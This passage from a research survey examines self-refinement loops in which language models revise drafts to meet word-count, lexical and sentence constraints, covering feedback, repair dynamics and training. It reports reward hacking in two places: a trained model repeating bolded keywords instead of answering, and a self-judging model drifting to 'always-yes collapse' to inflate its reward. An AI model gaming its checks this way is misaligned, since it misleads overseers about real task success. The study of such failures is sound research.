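The model writes a draft and the program tests it. If the draft breaks any rule, the model gets it back with the full list of violations and tries again, up to eight times. The same program decides final success, so its reports are correct by definition. Each of the 19 models faced 480 cases in each of three families:

- **Exact length.** The text must have an exact number of words, from 10 to 500, and contain three to five given words or phrases. The report states the current and required word counts, how many words to add or delete, and which phrases are missing.
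- **Lexical.** Given words must appear somewhere, stand at given positions or end given sentences. Three-quarters of these cases also fix the number of words or sentences.
- **Compositional.** The text must have a set number of sentences and also avoid certain words or keep each sentence within a length range.

The lexical and compositional cases come from COLLIE, and each has a human-written solution. The table shows joint success, meaning that one draft satisfies every rule, for nine of the models. The first figure in each pair is for the first draft, and the second is for the draft after up to eight revisions.

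| Model | Exact length | Lexical | Compositional | Mean final success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 5.2% → 99.6% | 71.9% → 99.8% | 96.5% → 100.0% | 99.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 7.3% → 99.0% | 52.9% → 98.8% | 98.5% → 99.2% | 99.0% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 6.7% → 96.2% | 51.3% → 82.3% | 96.9% → 99.8% | 92.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3.5% → 79.4% | 33.3% → 50.8% | 71.3% → 97.3% | 75.8% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 2.3% → 88.1% | 16.0% → 42.9% | 56.9% → 86.7% | 72.6% |
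| Qwen3.7 Plus | 2.9% → 43.0% | 47.3% → 65.4% | 91.9% → 98.5% | 69.0% |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.8% → 30.0% | 24.6% → 40.2% | 75.0% → 97.9% | 56.0% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.4% → 29.6% | 27.9% → 34.2% | 61.0% → 74.2% | 46.0% |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 0.2% → 1.5% | 22.7% → 24.2% | 26.0% → 26.5% | 17.4% |

The two best models almost never produced the exact length in their first drafts, but they fixed nearly all of those drafts when the loop correctly reported the violation. The third view of self-refinement, that models revise fairly well but check badly, describes these two models well but not Qwen3 1.7B, which gained almost nothing from perfect feedback.

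Model size doesn't explain the spread. Llama 3.1 8B had a higher mean than both the 70B version and Qwen3 32B, a model four times as large. Comparisons between the commercial and open models are less certain because the team ran most of the open models itself and turned off their "thinking" mode where it could, which may have put those models at a disadvantage.

Lexical constraints were harder to repair than the optimistic view suggests, but only a quarter of the cases simply require certain words to appear anywhere in the text. Even the base version of Llama 3.1 8B, which hasn't been trained to act as an assistant, succeeded on 88.3% of those. It failed every case in which a word had to appear at a given position or end a given sentence.

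### How repair goes over several rounds

The worked examples earlier set *s* at 0.7. In this experiment, GPT-5.6 Sol's first revision repaired about 94% of its few failed compositional drafts, 69% of its failed lexical drafts and 29% of its failed exact-length drafts. The corresponding figures for Llama 3.1 8B were 60%, 10% and 9%. A value of *s* for a model would therefore mean very little unless the rule were also specified.

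The result after one revision can also greatly understate what the loop will achieve. On exact length, GPT-5.6 Sol's success rate rose from 5.2% before revision to 32.4%, 63.0%, 84.3% and 96.0% after the first four revisions. Its chance of fixing a failed draft went up each time, probably because a draft that starts 30 words off may be only three words off after a revision or two. For all seven models the team accessed through online services, the chance of a fix was at least as high in revisions five and six as in the first two, so the earlier worry that only hopeless cases remain after a few rounds doesn't apply here.

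In the lexical cases, Llama 3.1 8B went from 33.3% to 47.1% in three revisions and gained less than four more points in the next five. Extra revisions also rarely fixed runs that had already failed. When the team continued 144 selected failures to 32 revisions, 12 succeeded, ten of them by Llama 3.1 8B. Another 19 filled the model's available context before they finished.

Meeseeks, a benchmark from the Chinese company Meituan, uses a similar loop on requests with many requirements. After each answer, the model receives feedback on the parts that were wrong. *Ask, Fail, Repeat* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) modelled this loop on ordinary use, in which people typically keep giving feedback until a response meets all their requirements. A later version, described in *Meeseeks* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), has more than 700 requests in Chinese and English. Nearly all models still fell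 short when allowed 20 turns of feedback.

### The same draft, different revisers

A model might finish with a low score because its first drafts were worse, leaving more to repair. Jiang and colleagues tested this by swapping drafts between models on 240 exact-length cases. Each reviser got the same text, target and required phrases.

| Model that wrote the draft | Success when Llama 3.1 8B revised it | Success when the writer revised it |
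|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 76.2% | 76.2% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 81.2% | 25.4% |
| Qwen3 14B | 84.6% | 15.8% |
| GLM-4 9B | 85.4% | 8.3% |

Llama repaired most drafts, no matter which model wrote them. Even with Llama's drafts, Gemma succeeded on only 33.8%, Qwen on 17.1% and GLM on 12.9%. Llama's lead ranged from 42.5 to 77.1 points across the six comparisons, and excluding drafts that were already correct barely changed it. Poor first drafts therefore can't explain the gap.

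Chat formatting accounts for some of the difference in results. Each model received the drafts and reports in its own chat format, with the markers it had seen in training. When Llama received the same exact-length task as plain text, its success rate fell from 79.0% to 47.7%, which was still well above what the other three models achieved in their own formats.

The wording of the feedback had a smaller effect and did not change the order of the three models. In a check on 60 cases with three versions of the message, Llama's success rate ranged from 65.0% to 83.3%, Gemma's from 25.0% to 36.7% and Qwen3 14B's from 10.0% to 18.3%.

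### Requested and actual changes

Exact-length reports ask for a definite number of words, so the request can be compared directly with the edit. Let *W*(*y*ₜ) be the word count of the draft after *t* revisions and *N* the target. The error before the next revision, and the change that the revision makes, are

*d*ₜ = *W*(*y*ₜ) − *N*

*a*ₜ = *W*(*y*ₜ₊₁) − *W*(*y*ₜ)

If a draft's length error is *d*ₜ and the model changes the length by *a*ₜ, the new error is *d*ₜ₊₁ = *d*ₜ + *a*ₜ. The requested change is *c* = −*d*ₜ. For example, a 97-word draft with a target of 100 has an error of −3, so the requested change is +3. If the model adds one word, the error shrinks to −2. If it adds ten, the change is in the right direction, but the error grows to +7.

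A response curve plots the requested change against the median actual change. For a perfect reviser, the two are always equal, so the curve is a straight line. The team kept each draft fixed and varied only the target, asking for additions and deletions of 1, 2, 5, 10, 20 and 50 words. They tested ten models on 24 texts, then repeated the test on 48 others. Each model's curves for the two sets of texts had a similar shape, so the errors were systematic and not just noise.

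The errors differed by model. Qwen3 32B tended to delete too many words and add too few. Qwen3 30B-A3B had a median change in word count of zero for every tested request between deleting 10 words and adding 20, though it might reword the text.

These habits have different effects when the model revises repeatedly. Suppose a draft is 40 words too long and the model always makes half the requested change. The error falls to 20, 10 and then 5, slowly approaching zero. If the same model also makes no change when the request is for ten words or fewer, the error stays at 10. A model that makes double the requested change goes from 40 words over to 40 words under, and then back again.

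Instruction training, which turns a base model into an assistant, changed the habits differently across models. The next table gives results on the 48 repeat texts. Its columns overlap because an edit in the right direction can overshoot far enough to increase the error.

| Model | Right direction | Larger error | No change in word count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, base | 30.7% | 51.2% | 46.2% |
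| Llama 3.1 8B, instruction-trained | 90.1% | 21.1% | 5.8% |
| Qwen3 8B, base | 39.1% | 47.3% | 35.9% |
| Qwen3 8B, instruction-trained | 47.4% | 14.2% | 49.8% |

After training, Llama nearly always edited in the right direction. Qwen made fewer harmful edits, but largely by leaving the length alone.

Qwen seems to register the report even though it doesn't act on it. The team trained a simple classifier on the model's internal activity just before it started a revision. The classifier correctly identified whether the draft was too long or too short 88.0% of the time, and whether the request was for two words or ten 80.7% of the time. The information was therefore present when the revision began, but a classifier of this kind can't show whether the model uses it.

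The curves should be treated with caution as a theory of revision. Gemma 2 9B's curve was fairly close to the ideal line, yet the model reached the exact-length target in only 29.6% of cases. The median edit can be right even when individual edits are too large or too small, and a near miss still counts as a failure. The curves were also only modestly accurate as predictors. When the team used them to predict edits in the ordinary eight-revision runs, a model's own curve was off by an average of 15.5 words, compared with 17.5 for one curve shared by all models. For six of the nine models in this comparison, predicting no change was more accurate than using the model's own curve.

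### Repeated drafts and earlier dialogue

In failed runs, models often returned an exact copy of an earlier draft, even though they received a correct list of faults each time. In the 19-model experiment, this happened at least once in 84.8% of failed exact-length runs, 78.7% of failed lexical runs and 90.2% of failed compositional runs. About half of the exact-length and lexical failures, and 71.2% of the compositional ones, ended with three identical drafts in a row. Others alternated among two to four versions.

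Among exact-length runs that were still failing after four revisions, those with more repeated drafts were much less likely to succeed later. After adjustment for the remaining error and other differences, the estimated odds of success for a run with only repeats were about 5% of those for a run with none. This doesn't show that repetition causes failure, since a model's inability to fix a draft may lead to both.

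One possible cause of the repetition is that Self-Refine keeps every earlier draft in the prompt. Several nearly identical drafts may make the model more likely to write another. To test this, Jiang and colleagues took runs that had begun to repeat and continued each one twice, once with the whole conversation and once with only the request, the current draft and the current report.

| Outcome on exact-length cases | Llama 3.1 8B, full history | Llama 3.1 8B, history removed | GLM-4 9B, full history | GLM-4 9B, history removed |
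|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final success | 10.8% | 21.7% | 3.3% | 8.3% |

Removing the history had a much larger effect on the next draft than on the final result. The share of runs in which the next draft was new rose by 42.2 percentage points for Llama and 49.2 for GLM, and edits went in the right direction more often. But about four in five Llama runs and more than nine in ten GLM runs still failed, and Llama's gain of nine successes in 83 runs is of borderline statistical significance.

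Results on the other two families were mixed. Across three models and three kinds of rule, removing the history changed the share of new drafts by between −60.6 and +36.0 points. Final success changed by at most about six points in either direction, excluding one combination with only 11 runs.

Part of the variation arises because, when the first revision copies the first draft, deleting the history recreates the prompt that led to the copy. This happened in 209 runs, and in 199 of them the model produced the same text again. Excluding such cases changed the effect on Qwen3 14B's sentence-length tasks from −31.7 points to +13.0.

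Some revision systems drop the conversation history. *Zero-Shot Strategies for Length-Controllable Summarization* (2025) describes a loop in which each revision uses only the source text, the latest summary and the target length, which keeps the prompt short. The loop also accepts any summary within a set percentage of the target, so with a 10% tolerance, a target of 100 words allows 90 to 110. If a model stalls a few words from the target, this tolerance probably helps more than a fresh conversation, provided that the user doesn't need an exact count.

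### Whether models resist edits to their own drafts

Models tend to overrate their own writing, so they might also reject valid corrections to it. *Self-Preference Is Weak or Absent in Verifiable Instruction-Following Revision* (Guey and Bougault, 2026) tested this on IFEval with four mid-tier models: GPT-4o mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and Llama 3.3 70B.

One experiment used 85 drafts that each broke at least one rule. For each draft, there was one small edit that IFEval's own program had confirmed would fix a violation without breaking any other rule. The model that had written the draft accepted or rejected the edit within the original conversation. A model from another family also accepted or rejected the edit, but in a new conversation that didn't show who had written the draft. Neither model was told that a program had approved the edit.

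Models that had written the text rejected 15.3% of the valid edits and fresh models rejected 20.4%, a difference of −5.1 points (95% interval −12.9 to +2.7). If anything, the models that had written the text accepted corrections slightly more often, but the interval includes zero.

The choice of comparison model makes even this difference hard to interpret. The four models rejected edits to their own drafts at similar rates, from 13.7% to 17.5%, while the comparison models' rejection rates ranged from 8.8% to 43.6%, depending on whose drafts they were judging. Llama's own rejection rate was ordinary, for instance, but it appears 28.2 points more accepting of edits to its own drafts because its comparison models were unusually strict. Having all three other families judge every draft would have largely removed this problem.

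The study is too small to rule out a modest bias, and it didn't include the strongest models. It also left out most rules that depend on counting, because violations of them rarely have a single small fix. But its result is consistent with the draft-swapping experiment, in which Llama 3.1 8B revised its own drafts about as successfully as other models' drafts. The absence of such a bias wouldn't mean that models use feedback well, since on reasoning questions they often keep a wrong answer despite correct feedback.

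Authors still rejected about one valid edit in seven. In 38 of 39 cases, they cited a flaw in the edit rather than a preference for the original. Some of these objections were reasonable. One edit inserted a required name into a limerick, and the author rejected it because it broke the rhyme scheme, which the program had not tested.

### Repairs that damage something else

Whether repairing one violation breaks another rule depends mostly on what the two rules have in common. In an early trial by Guey and Bougault, none of the small edits broke a rule that the draft had satisfied. For example, adding a postscript doesn't break a ban on commas if the postscript contains none. Rules about counts and positions are different because any word in the text can affect whether they are met.

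Suppose a sentence must have exactly 12 words, with "frisbee" as the fifth. The draft, "A man throws a frisbee and his dog catches it", has "frisbee" in the right place but is two words short, which the program reports. If the model changes the opening to "A young man throws a red frisbee", the length is right but "frisbee" is now the seventh word. Adding "every time" at the end instead fixes the length and leaves "frisbee" where it was. Both edits fix the reported violation, but only the second satisfies the whole request.

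A repair can also satisfy every rule but make the text worse, as Ferraz and colleagues' quality comparison on IFEval suggested. Jiang and colleagues looked for such damage by adding stricter content checks to two models' exact-length results. When the text also had to keep all its named entities, such as people and places, Llama 3.1 70B's success rate fell only from 88.1% to 85.2%, but Qwen3.7 Plus's fell from 42.9% to 31.3%.

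Success fell much further under another check, but most of that drop could be noise. The check required that an automatic measure of contradiction between neighbouring sentences not rise after revision. Llama lost 52% of its successes on this check, which lowered its success rate to 42.1%, and Qwen lost 55%. Even if revision had no effect on consistency, small random changes would raise the measure in about half of the texts.

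Adding required words can damage a text in a different way, because the easiest way to add a word is to make the text longer. An unrelated team, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *SELF-[IN]CORRECT*, repeated the Self-Refine experiment and found that the model often extended its previous sentence. Their example begins with a 39-word sentence about a uniformed motorcycle owner who performs "a quick tricep kiss" on a dance floor. The first revision keeps nearly all of it and adds a friend with a basket of fruit, bringing it to 52 words. The second adds a mother, a child and a patient waiting at the club entrance, bringing it to 78.

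Coverage can't fall when a model only adds text, so a model that revises this way can score well even if its additions are clumsy. Had there been a 50-word limit, the first revision would have fixed one violation but exceeded the limit.

The example doesn't test repair alone, because the model also wrote the feedback and got much of it wrong. The first comment listed "club", "owner" and "floor" as missing, although all three were in the sentence. The two revisions still added six of the 11 words that really were missing, including "fruit", "friend" and "mother". But when models compared successive versions on this task, they preferred the later one only 54.7% of the time.

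## Whether self-checking can be trained into a model

Models that miss violations in their own drafts may be unable to learn to catch them, or they may just need training. Training can improve critics, as it did for DeCRIM's critic, which learned from GPT-4-Turbo's judgments. It's less clear whether a model can learn to check its own writing.

Most studies of this question report only whether the final text complies. A higher compliance score can come from better first drafts (*a* in the break-even arithmetic), better checking (*r* and *f*) or better repair (*s*), so it doesn't by itself show that training improved self-checking.

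### A corrector trained on worse and better drafts

Welleck, Lu and colleagues (2022), in *Generating Sequences by Learning to Self-Correct*, left the writing model unchanged and trained a second model, the corrector, to rewrite its drafts. The method needs no human corrections:

1. The writing model produces several outputs for each request, and a program gives each a score *v*. For required words, *v* is coverage.
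2. The program pairs two outputs for the same request whenever one scores higher.
3. The corrector learns to turn the worse output of a pair into the better one.
4. The corrector's own rewrites join the pool, and the cycle repeats.

In step 3, the chance of training on a given pair, with worse output *y* and better output *y*′, is proportional to

exp(*α*[*v*(*y*′) − *v*(*y*)] + *β* sim(*y*, *y*′))

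The first term gives more weight to pairs with a large improvement, and the second to pairs with similar outputs. Suppose the worse draft is "A man throws a frisbee in the park", which lacks "dog" and "catch". The sentence in which the man's dog catches the frisbee is a better match for this draft than an unrelated sentence with all four words, so the corrector learns to edit rather than start again.

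The team tested this with GPT-2, a small model from 2019, on CommonGen's short word lists and on E2E, where the task is to turn structured data into sentences. The corrector made up to three rewrites.

| Method | Coverage on CommonGen | Coverage on E2E |
|---|---|---|
| Single draft | 91.4% | 91.5% |
| Draft and corrector | 94.6% | 98.8% |
| Draft and corrector, with a list of the missing words | 95.9% | Not tested |
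| Constrained decoding (NeuroLogic) | 97.7% | 96.9% |

The corrector recovered a net 37% of the missing words on CommonGen and 86% on E2E without reducing fluency. When a program listed the missing words, recovery on CommonGen rose to 52%, so the corrector had learned to find many, but not all, of the missing words by itself. Pairing each output with a better one mattered most in training. When the team used pairs in which the second output wasn't necessarily better, coverage reached only 91.8%, almost the same as with no corrector.

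This is good evidence that training can improve revision, but a program still did part of the checking. The program stopped the loop once every required word was present, so the corrector never had to detect that a sentence was finished and leave it unchanged.

In the team's mathematics experiments on GSM8K, the first answers were right 8.6% of the time. Accuracy rose to 21.3% when the corrector rewrote every answer and to 24.2% when it rewrote only the wrong ones. The difference implies that the corrector made about a third of the right answers wrong. On a mixture of easier problems, it did this to about a tenth of the right answers. The corrector was still useful because so few first answers were right.

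### Reinforcement learning from constraint checks

Reinforcement learning makes a model more likely to repeat outputs that earn a reward. With checkable constraints, the model writes several answers to one request, a program scores them, and training raises the probability of the better ones and lowers that of the rest. GRPO, a common version of the method, compares each answer's reward *R*ᵢ with the other rewards for the same request:

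*A*ᵢ = (*R*ᵢ − mean(*R*)) / sd(*R*)

If four of 16 answers pass and earn a reward of 1 while the rest earn 0, each passing answer has an *A* of +1.73 and each failing answer has an *A* of −0.58. If all 16 fail, their rewards are equal, so the model learns nothing from that request. Researchers therefore often give partial credit, so that an answer that satisfies five of six constraints earns more than one that satisfies two.

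Pyatkin and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 model this way, with one or several constraints in each request. Its IFEval score rose from 81.1% to 92.2%. On IFBench, whose constraints were not in the training data, it rose from 25.5% to 44.6%. Some of what the model learned therefore carried over to new constraints, though some was specific to the training constraints. Models did consistently worse on IFEval when the numbers in their training constraints came from a different range than those in the test, such as limits of 20 to 40 sentences in training and 1 to 20 in the test.

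When a program sets the reward during training, the model is rewarded only for what the program tests. In one example, a model had to work out the best price for a shop's flowers and answer in at least 972 words, using certain keywords and highlighting at least six passages. The trained model printed the keywords in bold over and over and didn't answer the question. Adding a reward for general quality reduced this kind of behaviour, but the IFBench score was then only 30%.

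In *VERIF*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2025) used both kinds of check. Code tested length, format and keywords, while QwQ-32B, a reasoning model, judged constraints such as style. The reward was the average of the two verdicts, each 0 or 1. They trained a Tülu 3 model on about 22,000 requests and then varied the source of the reward. CFBench, in the table, also tests style and content.

| What supplied the reward | IFEval | CFBench |
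|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 68.4% | 63% |
| Code for checkable constraints, QwQ for the rest | 84.5% | 72% |
| QwQ for all constraints | 81.7% | 70% |
| QwQ for the rest, nothing for checkable constraints | 76.2% | 73% |
| Code for checkable constraints, nothing for the rest | 74.7% | 59% |

Code was the better judge of checkable constraints, but replacing it with QwQ lowered the IFEval score by only 2.8 points, so a judge doesn't have to be perfect to be useful in training. Code alone did surprisingly poorly on IFEval, where code can check every constraint. Peng and colleagues point out that code could not check about 78% of the constraints in their training data, so checking with code alone left out most of each request. Pyatkin and colleagues also used code alone and got a much higher final score, which suggests that the training data were the problem.

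### Better drafts or better checks

Neither experiment included a separate round of revision. They show that training makes a model's answers more compliant, but not that it makes the model better at judging an answer. Before training, the Tülu 3 model in the VERIF experiment was already much more likely to comply at least once in 64 attempts than in a single attempt, so training could have raised its score mostly by making those compliant answers more common.

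A trained model can also gain less from self-refinement even if its checking hasn't changed, because its better first drafts leave less to fix.

Pyatkin and colleagues came closer to measuring repair. In some of their tests, the model received a request and a finished answer and had to rewrite the answer to meet a new constraint. The next table shows how Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct did on IFBench's constraints after three kinds of training.

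| Training requests | Score when writing from scratch | Score when rewriting |
|---|---|---|
| Writing only | 45.9% | 71.7% |
| Rewriting only | 34.7% | 68.6% |
| Both | 54.8% | 72.9% |

Training on writing transferred well to rewriting, but the reverse transfer was poor. The writing and rewriting results aren't directly comparable, since a rewriting request adds one constraint and a writing request can have more. The rewriting test also doesn't require the model to find a violation, because the request names the constraint that the answer has to meet.

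Peng and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model specifically to check, by teaching it to imitate about 130,000 of QwQ's judgments. They then used it to supply the rewards for constraints that code can't test. The writing model reached 80.0% on IFEval with this judge, compared with 77.1% with the untrained 7B model and 84.5% with QwQ. This suggests that a small model can learn to judge better, although the evidence is indirect and the judge was assessing another model's text.

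### Checking before the answer

Many recent models write out their reasoning before they answer. They can draft, check and revise the answer in that reasoning, which could make a separate self-refinement loop unnecessary.

Models don't necessarily use extra reasoning to check their answers. In *When Thinking Fails*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2025) asked models to reason step by step and then scored only the final answers. Reasoning lowered the IFEval scores of 13 out of 14 models. For example, Llama-3-8B satisfied 75.2% of constraints without reasoning and 59.0% with it. All the models did worse with reasoning on ComplexBench, a test with longer and more interdependent instructions.

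The team read the answers to all 541 IFEval prompts and more than 1,000 from ComplexBench. Reasoning often helped models follow JSON and other formats, and unusual lexical rules such as using the letter "q" six times. It hurt when models planned the content at length and overlooked a word limit, or when they added something helpful that broke a rule, such as an English translation in an answer that had to be entirely in another language.

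They also measured a small Qwen model's attention to the constraints while it wrote its answer. Attention usually dropped after reasoning, and it dropped further when reasoning made the answer worse. This fits the explanation that a long plan diverts the model's attention from the constraints, but it doesn't prove that the loss of attention caused the failures.

One remedy the study tested was self-reflection, in which the model reviewed its reasoning and answer in a second call, then kept or revised the answer. This raised IFEval scores for 11 of 14 models compared with reasoning alone. Compared with an ordinary answer without reasoning, seven of the 13 models with published scores did better and six did worse. Claude 3.7 Sonnet rose from 90.6% to 92.1%, while Llama-3-8B, at 65.1%, was still ten points below its ordinary answer. On ComplexBench, self-reflection made 10 of 14 models worse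 than reasoning alone. The models received no training for this second step, so the study measures only the effect of prompting.

In *Light-IF*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2025) tried to train models to check their own answers. They observed that reasoning models often restate the rules and write that they will check them, but never do, and called this "lazy reasoning". In their example, the prompt asks for a ten-sentence article about city sounds at night, in which the third word of the fourth sentence must be "light" or "lights". Qwen3-32B's reasoning included a reminder to check the requirements, but the model then wrote the article without checking. After training, the same model planned to use "under the neon lights", numbered the words and found that "lights" came fourth. It changed the sentence to "Under neon lights are whispered stories", where "lights" is third.

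The training had three stages:

1. **Rewarding longer reasoning.** The model earned a reward for satisfying constraints and a bonus for length if its answer was at least partly correct. Long, incorrect answers incurred a penalty. Planning and checking began to appear in the model's reasoning.
2. **Learning from examples.** The team selected 2,000 responses with correct answers and thorough checks, and trained the original model to imitate them.
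3. **Reinforcement learning with partial credit.** Code rewarded each constraint separately, with more for the harder ones. An exact number of sentences earned 0.20 and a set ending earned 0.02. Satisfying everything earned an extra 1.00.

The next table gives the share of IFEval and IFBench requests for which the model satisfied every constraint. SuperCLUE is a Chinese test of requests with many strict rules.

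| Model | IFEval | IFBench | SuperCLUE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 69.7% | 27.5% | 8.1% |
| After training on its own examples | 83.6% | 37.5% | 23.2% |
| Qwen3-32B | 83.4% | 36.4% | 23.4% |
| After training, with some examples from other models | 91.7% | 56.5% | 57.5% |

The smaller model is the more important case because its examples came from a version of itself rather than a stronger model. It performed about as well as a model almost 20 times its size. The gains on IFBench suggest that it learned more than a fixed set of rules.

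Training a model to imitate checks did not improve it consistently. In a separate test with examples from several models, a 1.7B model trained only on the second stage rose from 69.7% to 78.4% on IFEval but fell from 8.1% to 6.5% on SuperCLUE. Adding reinforcement learning raised the scores to 84.5% on IFEval and 23.1% on SuperCLUE, probably because imitation teaches a model what a check looks like, while the reinforcement learning reward depends on whether the answer complies.

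This is the best evidence here that a model can learn to check its own work, but it's incomplete. Wang and colleagues didn't measure how many violations the model detected in its reasoning or how often it reported one that wasn't there. The first stage also rewarded length, so some of the improvement could have come from more careful planning rather than checking. Researchers could separate the two by inserting known violations into the model's reasoning and seeing whether it corrects them.

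### Training on worked checks

A program can also write out the checks for the model to study. Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) did this in *ImproveAnyTask*, as part of an experiment in which an AI agent chose how to train another model. The agent diagnosed the model's errors, searched published research for methods, prepared the data and ran the training. In an extended 100-hour run, it tried to improve the IFEval score of Qwen3.5-4B-Base.

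The score rose from 66.7% to 74.5% after two rounds of ordinary instruction training. The seventh round introduced self-checking. Its training data combined 2,575 examples of reasoning from a larger model with about 18,000 correct answers. The system added explanations to these answers based on computed checks. For the 12-word frisbee sentence, such an explanation could give the word count and show that each required word is present. The score reached 85.2%, the highest of the run.

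The eighth round added about 8,000 more self-checking examples, focused on exact counts and lexical rules, and 562 reasoning examples from a larger model. The score then fell to 83.0%. The drop amounts to about ten of the 459 test prompts, so it could be chance. Still, it shows that more training on the hardest constraints doesn't guarantee a better result.

The 10.7-point rise between the second round and the seventh can't all be due to self-checking, because the model also trained on tens of thousands of other examples in between. The team tested the model with its thinking mode turned off, so the score measures how well it answered directly. The worked checks may have helped mainly by teaching it to write better first drafts. A program also did the counting in those checks, so a model can learn from them to write "12 words, within the limit" without learning to count words.

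### When the model's own verdicts supply the reward

If a model could judge its own answers accurately, it could use those judgments as rewards and improve without an external checker. Dash, Clavier and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Soft-SVeRL* on the kinds of constraints found in IFEval, so they could check with exact rules whether the model had really improved.

Their method turns each request into a checklist of yes-or-no questions. A language model answers each question about a draft, and the reward depends on how many answers are "yes". The team trained a version of Command R7B, a small model from Cohere, with different judges answering the questions. The runs in the table used different numbers of training steps, so small differences between their results mean little.

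| Judge | Training steps | IFEval |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 0 | 73.9% |
| The model itself, without safeguards | 400 | 55.1% |
| A frozen copy of the starting model | 200 | 73.8% |
| The model itself, with safeguards | 100 | 77.0% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 500 | 84.2% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 500 | 85.0% |
| Exact rules | 500 | 88.9% |

Without safeguards, training raised the model's measured reward but lowered its real compliance by almost 19 points. The model could earn more reward by writing better answers or by approving more of the answers it was already writing. Because the writer and judge shared the same weights, training could change either behaviour. The model drifted towards answering "yes" to everything, which the team calls "always-yes collapse".

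Wrong verdicts don't always do this much harm. If the judge has recall *r* and false-alarm rate *f* on a single constraint, a satisfied constraint earns an average reward of 1 − *f* and a broken one earns 1 − *r*. The difference between them is

(1 − *f*) − (1 − *r*) = *r* − *f*

Training pushes the model in the right direction as long as the judge flags violated constraints at a higher rate (*r*) than satisfied ones (*f*) and its errors are random. The push is weaker than a perfect judge would give. On the starting model's answers, GPT-OSS-20B caught about 72% of violations and raised false alarms on 13% of satisfied constraints, a difference of 0.59, and training still added ten points. A judge that always answers "yes" never flags a violation, so *r* = *f* = 0 and good and bad answers get the same reward.

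A judge's systematic errors are more dangerous than its random ones. If the judge always accepts a particular kind of mistake, the writer isn't penalized for it, and may make it more often if that helps satisfy the other constraints. A judge that shares the writer's blind spots is especially likely to have such errors, which could explain why the frozen copy produced no improvement even though its standards couldn't drift.

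The method had three safeguards. The model voted several times on each question, to reduce random errors. It also trained as a judge, using examples with known correct labels and recent answers on which its votes largely agreed. Finally, training penalized "yes" votes on answers that had failed its checklist. With all three, self-judging added 3.1 points, but this gain relied on correct labels from outside the model and was much smaller than the gain from a stronger judge.

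The checklist was another source of error. With GPT-OSS-20B as the judge, the model reached 82.4% after 200 steps when DeepSeek-R1 wrote the checklists, but only 75.1% when the starting model wrote them. A judge can answer every question correctly and still give the wrong reward if the checklist leaves out a constraint.

In *Instructions are all you need*, Ren, He and colleagues (2026) train a judge without asking the model to evaluate answers. They add constraints to a request one at a time and have the model answer each version. They use the answer written just after a constraint is added as an example of satisfying it, and the answer written just before as an example of breaking it. If the new constraint is a persuasive tone, for instance, the later answer will probably be more persuasive. They train a separate judge on these pairs, then use it to provide rewards for constraints that code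 can't test.

These labels can be wrong if the model ignores the new constraint or if its earlier answer already satisfied it by accident. Such errors seem to have been uncommon in this dataset, since people's rankings agreed closely with the labels when the team checked. They would probably be more common for a rule such as an exact character count, which a model often breaks even when asked to follow it.

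Ren and colleagues therefore kept code as the judge for checkable constraints. With rewards from both code and a trained judge, a 7-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 rose from 61.7% to 71.7% on IFEval. A rival method in which the model rewards itself reached 65.1%. When the team removed the code and used the trained judge to score every constraint, the IFEval score dropped by 4.2 points. The score on COLLIE, which tests exact counts and word positions, dropped by 6.9 points to 20.1%, about five points lower than before training.

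## Why the same loop fails on reasoning tasks

In 2023, asking a model to review its own answers to reasoning questions usually lowered its score. Huang and colleagues, who also questioned the gains on word lists, ran the best-known experiments on this. Models have changed a lot since then and some 2026 results are more favourable, so the scores are mainly of historical interest. The experiments are still a good starting point for explaining why a missing word is easier to fix than a wrong sum.

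### Scores with and without the correct answers

Huang and colleagues tested the loop on GSM8K, CommonSenseQA (multiple-choice questions about everyday situations) and HotpotQA (questions that require combining several facts). In each round, the model reviewed its answer and answered again with the review in its prompt. The model got no outside information in one version, while in the other the team used the correct answers to stop the loop as soon as the model was right.

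| Model and questions | First answer | After one round | After two rounds | When correct answers stopped the loop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, GSM8K | 95.5% | 91.5% | 89.0% | 97.5% |
| GPT-4, CommonSenseQA | 82.0% | 79.5% | 80.0% | 85.5% |
| GPT-4, HotpotQA | 49.0% | 49.0% | 43.0% | 59.0% |
| GPT-3.5, GSM8K | 75.9% | 75.1% | 74.7% | 84.3% |
| GPT-3.5, CommonSenseQA | 75.8% | 38.1% | 41.8% | 89.7% |

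GPT-4 initially answered 191 of a sample of 200 GSM8K questions correctly. After it reviewed its answers twice without help, only 178 were right, so it must have spoiled at least 13 correct answers. When the answer key was used to limit revision to the nine wrong answers, GPT-4 fixed four of them. It could therefore fix some of its mistakes, but it started with so few that unaided review spoiled more answers than it fixed.

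The wording of the review prompt, "find problems with your answer", probably made the damage worse because it implies that there are problems. The team tried three prompts with more neutral wording. With these, GPT-4-Turbo's score on GSM8K went from 91.5% to 90% or 91% after two rounds, a drop of one to three questions out of 200 that could be chance. Llama 2 still fell from 62.0% to between 30.5% and 41.5% with the same prompts.

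The collapse of GPT-3.5 on CommonSenseQA is different because wrong options in a multiple-choice question often look plausible. One question asks what would result from a fencing thrust at a person with a sharp sword. GPT-3.5 correctly chose "puncture wound". When reviewing its answer, it reasoned that fencing swords usually have blunt tips, overlooked the word "sharp" and switched to "competition".

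### A spoiled solution and a repaired sentence

In one GSM8K question, Terry eats two yogurts a day, four yogurts cost $5, and the task is to find how much he spends in 30 days. GPT-3.5 first calculated correctly that he needs half a set of four each day, which costs $2.50, and that he spends $75 in 30 days.

When asked to find problems, GPT-3.5 reported a mistake in the total. It correctly recalculated that yogurt costs $2.50 a day and that Terry needs 15 sets for 30 days, but then multiplied those two figures and got $37.50. It should have multiplied the daily cost by 30 days or the $5 price by 15 sets, either of which gives $75. The final answer kept the $37.50.

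By contrast, a task might require a sentence that uses "dog", "frisbee", "catch" and "throw". If the draft is "A man throws a frisbee to his dog", a search for the four words shows that only "catch" is missing, and adding "who catches it" fixes this. A false alarm about "dog" would do little harm, because the sentence would still meet the requirement if the model added a second dog.

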